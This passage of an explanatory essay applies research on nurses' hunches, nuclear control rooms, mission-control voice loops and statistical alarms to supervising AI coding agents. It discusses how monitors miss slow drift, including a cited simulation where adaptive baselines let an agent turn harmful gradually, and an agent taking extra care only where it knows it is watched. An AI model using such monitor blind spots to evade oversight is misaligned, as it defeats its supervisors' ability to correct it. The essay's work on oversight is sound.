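People who fixate hold on to a mistaken explanation without such a test. In studies of nuclear plants and steel mills, operators kept to an assessment that was correct, or at least plausible, when they formed it, and discounted later evidence that the situation had changed. Someone new to the situation often saw the problem. Klein and colleagues suggest that fixation may be more common among experts, who are better equipped to explain away inconvenient data. For example, a supervisor who knows the billing program well can think of several innocent reasons for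 a missing cent, and so may be less likely than a newcomer to investigate it.

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes a self-reinforcing loop behind fixation. As a diagnosis seems more plausible, a person gives less weight to new evidence, so contrary evidence does less to lower the diagnosis's plausibility, which keeps rising. The paper builds on Rudolph's experiment with 39 trainee anaesthetists in a simulated operating theatre. The patient's oxygen level was falling because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube, but several other diagnoses seemed possible at first.

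| How the trainees worked | Number | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixated on one diagnosis | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Tested diagnoses thoroughly | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

More trainees failed by jumping between diagnoses than by fixating on one. Those who jumped considered more possibilities than anyone else, so telling them to keep an open mind would not have helped. The successful trainees took enough steps with each diagnosis to rule it out. Rudolph's *Into the big muddy and out again* attributes such failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than weak technical knowledge. Because all 39 participants were trainees, the suggestion that experts fixate more often remains a conjecture.

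Some experienced people limit in advance how long they will keep explaining things away. A firefighter told the interviewers about setting "an egg timer in my mind" when a fire was not going as expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse. A surgeon who could not identify a duct through the camera allowed five more minutes before changing to open surgery. The billing agent's supervisor could decide on Monday that someone will check 20 edits in full if the agent's notes have not explained the drop in reading by Friday.

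### How often the worry is right

Klein and colleagues drew on more than 1,000 accounts from earlier projects and added eight interviews, five with firefighters and three with surgeons. They did not code the accounts or count how often anything occurred, and because memory distorts events, they treated the accounts as a source of hypotheses. The accounts provide no false-alarm rate, because a nurse who remembers ten successes could tell the same stories whether she had worried about 12 babies or about 1,200. Militello asked nurses about mistaken hunches and missed cases, but used the answers to study their strategies, not to calculate how often they were right. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often describe being worried before vital signs change, but all the evidence was retrospective.

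Better evidence comes from asking people to record their worry before anyone knows the outcome. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four adult wards score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. The nurses recorded a score at the start of each shift and whenever their worry changed, over 31,159 patient-shifts. Reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 380 (77%) of the 492 possible deteriorations the nurses identified. The risk of a transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day overall, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4.

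The nurses' worry was clearly informative, although even the highest score was usually not followed by a transfer within a day. The nurses could see the vital signs, so the study can't show how much of their accuracy came from tacit impressions. They also phoned a doctor or other clinician in at least 93% of cases when their worry score rose to 2 or more, and these calls may have caused some of the transfers the study counted as successful predictions.

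*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) came closer to isolating tacit detection. Doctors in Belgium recorded their clinical impression of each child and, separately, any feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. They judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong in two of those six children and in 44 of the others. The hit rate was therefore 33% and the false-alarm rate 1.3%, giving a d-prime of about 1.8, almost the same as that of the cautious Supervisor B in the earlier example. Only one gut feeling in 23 was right, mainly because serious infections were rare. With just six cases, all these figures except the false-alarm rate are very uncertain.

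The strongest contextual influence on the doctors' gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. Although the doctor knows more medicine, the parent knows better what is normal for that child. A user who works with an agent every day may have a similar advantage over the engineer responsible for it.

Other studies of children have been less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever in an emergency department, found that a sense of alarm alone did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, although a sense of reassurance helped to rule it out. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a large study of children with respiratory infections, gut feeling strongly influenced whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics or referred a child to hospital, but after adjustment for other factors,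 there was no strong evidence that it predicted a worse outcome. Prompt treatment might have prevented some bad outcomes, so this result doesn't show that the feelings were wrong. Supervisors who pause an agent on a hunch will have the same difficulty, because they won't see what it would have done.

Experience also helps less in these studies than the story of the two nurses suggests. Romero-Brufau and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 79% of concerns from nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of concerns from newer nurses. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings than junior doctors, and that these were no more accurate. They suggest that doctors gradually learn to reason consciously about the signs behind such feelings. In *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents*, more experienced trainees were better at correcting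 problems but not at detecting them. Militello was surprised to find few differences between experts and less experienced nurses, although the less experienced group had only five nurses, all with at least two years in nursing.

Even when an experienced operator recognizes a problem early, others may not act on the warning. Romero-Brufau and colleagues found that when a nurse's worry rose to the maximum during a shift, the nurse called a clinician in 98% of cases, and the clinician came to the bedside in 43%. In another of Klein and colleagues' cases, a nurse noticed fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and told the nurse in charge that she thought they were seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors were stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen level fell with each one. His tongue also moved slightly as if he were sucking, but babies born that early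 don't normally have a sucking reflex. Two nights after first reporting the tremors, the nurse persuaded a doctor to order tests, which confirmed her explanation and found severe bleeding in the brain. The baby recovered after treatment.

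## How do control-room crews find trouble that no instrument reports?

The crew of a nuclear power plant can't look directly at the reactor and learns almost everything about it from instruments. Su and Yurcik (2005) write in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* that a control room typically has hundreds of indicators, and that operators could follow thousands of measurements. An AI agent's supervisor is in a similar position, learning about the work mostly from traces, test results and the agent's own reports.

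### Ordinary shifts at three plants

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, examined what operators do when they monitor a plant in normal operation. Researchers had often assumed that this was a vigilance task, in which a person waits for a rare signal while little happens. An earlier paper on the fieldwork, *Operator monitoring during normal operations*, reports that the team observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. Both plants were in Canada, according to Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*. One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology.

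Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, then followed 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. These operators used many of the same strategies but mostly carried them out through different actions. An operator might call up a graph, for example, rather than walk over to a chart recorder as in an older plant. The strategies therefore seem to come more from the demands of the job than from particular equipment, which gives some reason to look for equivalents in supervising agents.

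The researchers watched real plants running normally and did not measure how well anyone detected faults, so their work is good evidence of what experienced operators do, but not of how many problems each habit catches. They also didn't study AI agents, so the comparisons with agents in the rest of this section are inferences.

### A background that is never quiet

Mumaw and colleagues found that the hard part of monitoring was picking out the signs that mattered from a noisy background, rather than spotting a faint abnormal sign against a quiet one. As Su and Yurcik summarise the study, some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair. The same alarm could appear because a part had failed or because a technician was working on it.

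To notice a new problem, operators need to compare the control panel with the plant's current condition, including its existing faults, rather than with its design. This baseline changes whenever a repair begins or ends. If 40 indicators are already abnormal for known reasons and another becomes abnormal, an operator who remembers the 40 explanations can identify the new problem instead of seeing 41 departures from the design.

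An abnormal reading can also persist for a new reason. If a pump's pressure is low during a repair and stays low afterwards because of a leak, the indicator doesn't change. Only someone who knows the repair is over will find the reading odd.

O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, distinguish abnormal findings from unexpected ones. An abnormal finding departs from how the system should work, and an unexpected one departs from the operator's understanding of what is happening. A reading can be either, both or neither:

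| | Within normal limits | Outside normal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A steady level in a tank that nobody is using | An alarm from a pump under repair |
| Unexpected | A steady level in a tank that a pump should be draining | An alarm with no known cause |

A simple alarm goes off only when a level crosses a limit, so it can't distinguish the two steady tanks. An operator notices the second tank because they expect its level to fall and it doesn't. The refund file that the billing agent never opened was the same kind of sign, because an expected event didn't happen.

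O'Hara and colleagues call monitoring data-driven when something like a flashing light attracts the operator's attention, and knowledge-driven when the operator decides where to look. The model Roth and her colleagues built from their fieldwork emphasises knowledge-driven monitoring and the changes operators make to their control rooms to support it. O'Hara and colleagues warn that, in knowledge-driven monitoring, an operator who misunderstands the situation may look in the wrong place.

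An agent's trace is noisy too. Even when the work succeeds, the trace may contain failed commands, retries, warnings about old software and tests that fail at random. A supervisor who investigates every error will spend most of their time on harmless ones. A short list of known oddities, with the reason for each, would probably help more than another alert.

### How operators adapt their instruments

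Roth describes operators as "finishing the design" of the control room. They made important information easier to see, removed meaningless changes, and created information the designers had not planned to provide.

Crews also learned which instruments to distrust. O'Hara and colleagues explain that operators look for other evidence before accepting an alarm, because serious faults are rare and a needless shutdown is expensive. Suppose a leak occurs on one shift in a thousand, and each of three instruments indicates a leak on 95% of the shifts that have one and 5% of those that don't. If an operator has only one instrument and it indicates a leak, the chance of a real leak is about 2%. With two instruments that both indicate one, the chance is 27%, and with three it is 87%. The figures for two and three instruments assume that the instruments err independently, which wouldn't be true of gauges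 connected to the same faulty sensor.

A supervisor could check an agent's report against the program's change history, the company's database or customer complaints. Independent instruments are harder to find for an agent than for a pump, because an agent often writes the program, its tests and the report on both. If the billing agent wrongly believes that invoices and refunds share a rounding function, all three may contain the same error.

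O'Hara and colleagues describe operators manipulating an automatic feature so that it would stop setting off nuisance alarms. An agent's supervisor could similarly reduce noise by muting a test that often fails at random, hiding routine retries, or separating spelling corrections from new tax rules before counting the files read. A mute may remain after the reason for it has gone, so each one should probably have an expiry date. Some of the noise in a plant also stops when repairs finish, but the natural variation between an agent's runs continues.

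Operators also created new alarms, sometimes by changing the limits on existing ones. For example, an operator might need to drain a tank from 80% full to 40%, at 1% a minute, when its low-level alarm is set at 20%. If the operator temporarily raises the limit to 45%, the alarm will sound after 35 minutes, leaving five minutes to get ready to close the valve. The alarm then works as a reminder instead of a fault warning, and it sounds sooner if the tank drains faster than planned.

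The billing agent's supervisor could do something similar after installing a new model. If the number of files the agent read per edit fell as it did before, an alarm set at a weekly average of nine would go off in the fourth week, and a temporary limit of ten would set it off in the third. As long as the type of work stayed the same and the agent was working properly, the weekly average would fall below ten by chance only about once in 400 weeks. Unlike a tank's level, which at some point requires someone to act, a low file count could only remind the supervisor to read some edits.

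Written records help crews detect changes too slow to notice during one shift. Su and Yurcik report that operators used logs and longer-term status binders to recall what had happened on earlier shifts or over several weeks. An operator might record a pump bearing's temperature at each round and see it rise from 61 to 65 degrees in a week, although no two consecutive entries differ by more than a degree.

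Agents have an advantage here because the trace already records every step, and software can calculate a trend from it months later. But an operator who writes down a temperature has to go and read it, and may notice something else on the way, while an automatic graph doesn't give anyone a reason to look. An agent's supervisor could also keep a log by hand, reading three edits every Friday and writing a sentence on how thorough they seemed. The log would preserve an impression from the first week that no software had recorded, though the supervisor's standards could drift along with the agent.

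Operators also left reminders in the control room itself. One might leave a chart recorder's door open so that anyone walking past would see that the reading needed watching. A pinned comment on the refund file or a coloured flag beside the agent's name could serve the same purpose, but only for people who open that page. O'Hara and colleagues explain that older control rooms gave each display a permanent place, whereas a computer-based one may have hundreds or thousands of displays and show only a few at a time. They also found that busy operators spent less effort finding and arranging displays, and so could miss information they needed. Some anaesthesia staff plugged fake input modules into a patient monitor to keep its graphs in a particular arrangement.

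Unlike an open recorder door, a reminder about an agent can also change the behavior the supervisor means to watch. If the supervisor writes "watch how it handles refunds" in a file that the agent reads, the agent may take more care with refunds and no more care with anything else, so the supervisor would be watching the only part of the work that had improved.

When the instruments weren't enough, control-room operators talked to colleagues elsewhere in the plant about particular systems and equipment, and asked them to look. Walking through the plant also helped operators interpret what they later saw on the panels. The closest equivalent for the billing agent would be to buy something from a test account, return it and check the refund to the cent. The supervisor would then see the actual result instead of relying on the agent's account of it. But someone sent to check a valve may also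 hear a bad bearing or smell hot oil on the way. Software gives few such accidental signs, so a supervisor who tests refunds will probably learn only about refunds.

### A command sent and a state reached

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. But the light depended on the electrical signal that controlled the valve, not the valve's position, so it went out when the system sent the command to close.

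Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another indicator misled the operators into thinking that the system had too much water, so they turned off emergency pumps that were adding more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* says this contributed to the meltdown of the reactor core.

The crew could check the valve indirectly, because escaping water and steam heat the pipe beyond it. Operators read the temperature of that pipe, and it was high. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to high readings there and did not conclude that it was stuck open.

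The billing agent's supervisor could confuse a command with its result in the same way:

| | Three Mile Island | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Close the relief valve | Install the new refund rule |
| Easy sign to misread | The light goes out | The agent reports that the command ran without an error |
| State that matters | The valve is closed | Customers receive the right refund |
| More direct check | Temperature in the pipe beyond the valve | A refund to a test account |

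The GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong folder made this mistake too. A harness could require the agent to check the resulting state after every important command. Having separate software do the check would be safer, since an agent that misunderstands the task may check the wrong thing. The supervisor would still need to decide which states matter, and to treat a familiar bad reading as unexplained until someone confirms its cause.

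### The next shift

The loss of water stopped when the crew closed a second valve on the same pipe. One of the operators later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this, but also that the crew had run out of other ideas. The supervisor, unlike the crew, had not spent the previous two hours fitting the readings into an explanation.

Shift handovers regularly bring new people into a control room. The operators that Mumaw and colleagues observed used handovers to learn the state of the plant and any situation that needed attention, and O'Hara and colleagues mention that operators also walk along the control panels when shifts change. The incoming operator can therefore compare the previous crew's account with the instruments and ask about anything that doesn't match. But if the outgoing crew wrongly dismisses a problem by saying "that pipe is always hot", the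 incoming operator may dismiss it too.

When one agent session ends and another continues from its notes, the new session may never inspect the program. A harness could require this, for example by having the new session describe how refunds work from the current code before it reads the notes. Software could then list the differences between that description and the notes. Unlike an incoming operator, who can question the outgoing one, the new session usually can't question the old one, but it could search the old trace if the harness has kept it. A human supervisor who takes over from a colleague could also read some recent edits before hearing what the colleague thinks of the agent.

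### Overhearing other people's trouble

Colleagues on the same shift also help one another without a formal report. Luff, Heath and Greatbatch found that London Underground controllers thought aloud while changing the timetable in a crisis, and others nearby picked up the changes that affected their own schedules without interrupting. *Surveying the scene* (Luff, Heath and Jirotka, 2000) describes how developers have since tried to build such awareness of other people's activities into software.

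NASA's mission control used voice loops, audio channels that many people can hear but only some may speak on, to do this for people in different rooms. In *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods observed flight controllers for more than 130 hours, during parts of four missions and 27 simulations. Each controller usually listened to at least four loops at once: one for exchanges with the flight director, one for exchanges with the astronauts, one for talking to specialist support staff in a back room, and one for conferences with other teams.

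In one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw a sudden change in her data. She asked her support staff about it and warned a related controller, while listening for signs that the astronauts or other teams had noticed anything strange. She learned the cause when she overheard the electrical controller tell the flight director that an electrical bus, which distributes power, had failed.

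Explaining an anomaly could take much longer than noticing it. On the STS-62 mission, controllers noticed unusually high pressure at a fuel pump inlet and asked the astronauts to open some valves. This and four further interventions produced unexpected and contradictory results. Over several days, the controllers and engineers generated 19 competing explanations, including a fuel leak that would have started a fire during re-entry. They finally settled on water that had frozen and thawed in the fuel line.

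The loops also helped warnings reach someone who could act on them. During the launch of STS-76, a specialist in the back room noticed that the amount of hydraulic fluid was falling and told the mechanical systems controller. The two separately estimated the rate of loss, compared their figures and settled on 0.3% to 0.6% a minute. Controllers generally knew that a loss of 1% a minute would mean aborting the ascent, so when the controller reported the leak to the flight director, everyone listening could tell that the launch would continue. Many of them began listening to the mechanical team's loop, which gave them time to work out how a shorter mission would affect their systems before anyone asked.

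Patterson and colleagues argue that the voice loops worked partly because controllers passed on events instead of raw data. "There is a hydraulic leak" is more useful to the electrical team than a screen of pressures, because an expert has already interpreted the readings. Controllers could also tell from the amount of talk that a problem was spreading. Those who weren't assigned to STS-76 preferred to listen to the launch in an empty room rather than watch it from the observation deck, because they learned more that way. These reasons are plausible, but the study didn't compare missions with and without voice loops, so it can't show how many more problems people would have missed without them.

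For agents, the simplest equivalent would be a shared channel where supervisors briefly report what they notice, even if they can't explain it. The billing agent's supervisor might write that the agent's edits seem thin this week, and a colleague whose agent uses the same model might report the same. That would suggest the cause is in the model or a shared part of the harness. Software could also show how busy each agent is, including how often it retries a command, as a substitute for hearing the talk increase.

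The agents' output would be harder to overhear. Controllers could follow several voice loops because listening left their eyes free, but a supervisor has to read a trace. At 150 words a minute, a computer voice would take over an hour to read out the roughly 10,000 words from one typical Claude Code session, and a supervisor probably couldn't follow four such sessions at once. Short event reports would be quick enough to listen to, but the agent would be writing them about its own work. By contrast, the person who reported the leak on the voice loop had watched the hydraulic system from outside, and a second person had estimated the leak rate separately.

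## Why do alarms miss slow change, and why do people stop heeding them?

Software can check every edit an agent makes without tiring, so an automatic alarm seems a simpler safeguard than handovers and voice loops. The usual alarm compares a single new measurement with a fixed limit. Factories have done this since the 1920s with the Shewhart chart, which signals when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from the normal average. If the process is stable and its variation follows a bell curve, about one measurement in 370 (0.27%) will cross that limit by chance, according to JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*.

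Such an alarm could never go off if it checked the billing agent's edits one at a time. The agent normally reads 12 files per edit with a standard deviation of five, so the lower limit would be 12 − 15, or minus three files. Averaging each day's edits helps because, at ten edits a working day, the daily average has a standard deviation of only 5/√10, or about 1.6 files, which raises the limit to 7.3. But if the agent read only about ten files per edit from then on, the daily average would fall below 7.3 on only about 4% of days, and the alarm would take about 24 working days to go off.

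### Adding up small shortfalls

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, remembers earlier measurements. To detect a fall, software calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (mean − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is the day's average and the mean is the normal average of 12. Each day, the software adds the shortfall, mean − x_t, to a running total and subtracts an allowance k for ordinary variation. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit h. To detect a rise, the software uses x_t − mean instead.

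The allowance depends on the change that the operator wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half of that change. For a fall of one standard deviation, or 1.6 files, k is 0.8. A common choice for h is five standard deviations, here 7.9 files. The following invented figures show a normal first day, after which reading drops to about ten files per edit:

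| Day | Files read per edit | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 12.0 | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 11.5 | −0.3 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |

No day comes close to the fixed limit of 7.3, and day 4 looks normal, but the running total passes 7.9 on day 8. The total also helps the supervisor explain the change. It was last at zero on day 1, so the fall probably began around day 2, and the supervisor can look up what the operator changed then. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a quality control textbook, estimates the new level as the old mean minus k, minus the total divided by the number of days since it was last zero. Here that is 12 − 0.8 − 8.3/7, or 10.0 files.

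The textbook chapter and JMP give the average number of measurements before each type of alarm goes off:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These figures assume that k is half a standard deviation and h is five standard deviations, that both alarms detect rises as well as falls, and that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. With daily averages, a shift of half a standard deviation in the billing agent's reading is 0.8 of a file. The fixed limit would take about seven months of working days to detect that shift. The cumulative sum would take less than two months and raise fewer false alarms. Setting k to half a standard deviation suits a shift of one standard deviation, so an operator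 who expected shifts half that size could detect them sooner by halving k and adjusting h to match.

The fixed limit detects shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations faster than cumulative sums do, so people run both, as the textbook chapter describes. The billing agent's original fall, from 12 files to three in eight weeks, was large enough for a plain limit on weekly averages to catch. Cumulative sums are more useful for smaller losses, or for losses spread over a year.

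An operator could also tighten the fixed limit. Moving it from three standard deviations to two cuts the average delay in detecting a half-sigma shift from 155 days to 14, but raises the false alarm rate from one every 370 days to one every 22. A company that tracked five daily measures for each of 30 agents would then get about seven false alarms a day. With cumulative sums, it would get about one every three days.

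### A baseline that moves with the agent

Both methods compare new measurements with a baseline, which can become outdated when an agent's work changes for good reasons. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal. It recommends recalculating the baseline from recent data, using weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. It also says that fixed thresholds miss gradual drift. However, recalculating the baseline can also hide gradual drift.

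Suppose an agent's daily average falls by r standard deviations every day. On day t, it is r × t below where it began. If the baseline is the average of the previous w days, those days are on average (w + 1)/2 days old, so the baseline is r × (t − (w + 1)/2) below the starting point. The gap between the new measurement and the baseline is therefore

r × t − r × (t − (w + 1)/2) = r × (w + 1)/2

The t cancels out, so the gap stays the same however long the decline lasts. With a fall of 0.02 standard deviations a day and a 30-day window, the gap is 0.02 × 15.5, or 0.31 standard deviations. After 300 days, the agent has moved six standard deviations from its starting point, but the gap is still 0.31.

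For the billing agent, this means reading about 0.03 fewer files per edit each working day. Over 300 working days, its reading falls from 12 files per edit to about 2.5, but after the first month, each day's average is expected to be only about half a file below the rolling baseline. A three-sigma alarm around that baseline would go off about once in 250 days, compared with once in 370 if nothing had changed. The same alarm around a fixed baseline would have an even chance of going off by about day 60, when the agent was still reading ten files per edit.

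Shortening the window to seven days makes the problem worse, because the gap shrinks to 0.08 standard deviations. A cumulative sum against the 30-day baseline would do better than a plain limit, since even a constant gap of 0.25 standard deviations sets it off after 139 days on average. But a supervisor who responded by comparing today with last month would see a difference of half a file and probably dismiss the alarm.

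*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports that in simulated groups of agents, fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while adaptive ones let an agent turn harmful unnoticed if it did so slowly enough. An operator could keep both, using a rolling baseline to detect sudden faults and a frozen record of the first month to detect drift. When the frozen record became outdated, someone would have to decide to replace it and write down why. Control-room crews make a similar decision when they reset an alarm limit, but a rolling baseline resets every night without anyone judging whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

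### Choosing a measure and a reference period

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of these methods. An operator scores the model's work over time, calculates a statistic from the scores so far, and sets an alarm limit that keeps false alarms rare during a reference period of normal behaviour. No score suits every case, so someone has to choose one. The method also depends on the model having actually behaved normally during the reference period.

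A short reference period may make the baseline too imprecise. If the operator calculates the billing agent's baseline from its first week of 50 edits, the baseline has a standard error of 0.7 of a file. That is nearly half the standard deviation of a daily average, or about as large as the half-sigma shift the operator hopes to detect. If the baseline were half a standard deviation too high, a steady agent would trigger the cumulative-sum alarm after about 38 days instead of 465. If it were too low by the same amount, the first half-sigma of real decline would look like a return to normal. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, which would reduce the standard error to between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, but that still isn't small compared with slow drift.

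The kind of work can also change during or after the reference period. This is another reason to count spelling corrections and new tax rules separately, though each average is then based on fewer edits. Similar tasks also tend to arrive together, whereas the textbook delays assume that each measurement is independent of the last.

An alarm can be useless if it tracks the wrong score, however good its statistics are. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn conversations in which they had to track things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact right answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, and it fell even in conversations where the questions never got harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation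 history, they averaged between 65% and 71% over the same later turns.

Şenol then tested whether scores that can be computed without knowing the right answer could have warned of the collapse. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed, while the logical coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed. A model that has the stock wrong can still reason coherently from that error and give the same wrong answer each time, so an alarm set to detect a fall in stability would not have gone off.

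The reference period was also unreliable, because the decline began on the first turn, before any detector could establish what was normal. The conversations meant to serve as examples of stable behaviour collapsed too. In the runs with full conversation history, detectors monitoring scores other than accuracy caught at most 11% of the changes in difficulty that Şenol had scheduled. One detector also had to fill a 20-turn window and then ignore its first 20 values, so it couldn't go off before turn 40. The models were small or old, and newer ones may keep track of a warehouse for much longer. But any operator who uses the first month as a baseline assumes that the agent was working well that month, and only checking the work itself can confirm this.

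A single stream of work also contains limited information. Şenol derived the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a simple threshold on a moving average can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁ × σ₀ + z₂ × σ₁) / √(m × W)

W is the number of turns in the average, m is the number of conversations pooled together, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. The two z values depend on how rare false alarms and misses have to be. With normal accuracy of 80%, a 20-turn average, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a detector can find a drop of 24 percentage points or more from one conversation. Pooling six conversations lowers this threshold to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. These figures assume the detector checks the data only once. In simulations where detectors checked at every turn, one conversation was enough only for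 drops of about 50 points, six conversations for drops of about 20, and 18 for drops of about 10.

Pooling works when the same fault affects every agent at about the same time, such as after a change to a shared model. If each of 18 agents stops following a different rule in a different week, the pooled average will hardly move in any week.

### When 98% of warnings are false

An alarm that goes off in time still needs somebody to act on it. Warnings about agents can be as unreliable as those from the single leak gauge in the control room, which were right only about 2% of the time. If one in 1,000 of an operator's agent runs goes bad, and the alarm flags 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the sound ones, only about one warning in 54 is real.

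Catching more of the bad runs would barely make the warnings more reliable. Even if the alarm caught every bad run, only 2% of its warnings would be real, because sound runs far outnumber bad ones and produce nearly all the warnings. For half the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

A supervisor who checked 50 of these warnings would have a 39% chance of finding that every one was false, so an alarm that works as designed can look broken. Someone who stops checking won't find the occasional real fault, and so no longer gets any evidence that the alarm is worth checking.

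Ignoring such an alarm may be reasonable. A typical Claude Code session produces about 10,000 words, which take around 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 54 sessions to find one bad run would take 36 hours. If fixing a bad run later usually takes less time than that, reading every flagged session in full isn't worthwhile. A company whose bad runs could send out thousands of wrong refunds would decide differently, but it would also have good reason to pay for an alarm with fewer false positives, or for a quick second check before anyone reads the whole session.

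The arithmetic gives a reason why people might stop responding to alarms, but it doesn't show that they do. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, describes an experiment in which participants had to pick out target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of all those shown, at one of three speeds. The speed affected how well people detected the targets, but the proportion did not. This is some evidence against the idea that rarity alone makes people overlook the alarms that matter. However, the experiment measured whether people could pick out a target, not whether a supervisor who has already dismissed 50 warnings will open the next one.

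Engineers who manage industrial alarms do believe that people learn to ignore poor ones. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), treats a high alarm rate in a stable plant as a sign that operators will doubt the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them. It adds that when a plant is unstable, operators with a poor alarm system may notice a problem but give up on the alarms and look for the cause by other means. This is professional judgement based on plants, and it fits the arithmetic better than it fits Stanton's result.

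### How many alarms one person can handle

Three publications set the usual limits for industrial plants. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, which first published it in 1999. A fourth edition with new material on remote sites came out in 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart is IEC 62682, which the IEC (2022) last revised in December 2022. The IChemE Safety Centre combines their targets with its own levels for poor performance:

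| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms left active for over 24 hours | Under 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because priorities don't help the operator choose what to do first if every alarm is marked urgent.

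Operators are allowed ten minutes per alarm so that they have time to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. The precise numbers have a weaker basis. They come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, which gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* says that validating the targets would take more human-factors research.

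Alarm rates in real plants have far exceeded one every ten minutes, or 72 in a 12-hour shift. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an incident at an Esso plant in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a shift of that length, or about 12 a minute.

Alarms can meet the target and still not be worth heeding. If the operator in the example above ran agents 1,000 times in an eight-hour day, the supervisor would get about 51 warnings, or one every nine and a half minutes. That is almost exactly the recommended average for a plant, but typically 50 of the 51 warnings would be false. The supervisor would need 34 hours to read one day's flagged sessions in full. Some agents also request approval before risky actions, which would add to the load.

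*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets a stricter test than an alarm rate. Every alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. Drift alarms easily fail this test. "Files read per edit have fallen" doesn't call for any particular action, and since nothing has visibly broken, it is easiest for the supervisor to wait and see. The supervisor could define a response in advance, such as reading 20 recent edits in full and checking whether the unread files mattered. If nobody has time to do that, there is little point in having the alarm.

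### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Flammable liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. A display had also misled operators about the state of a valve at Three Mile Island.

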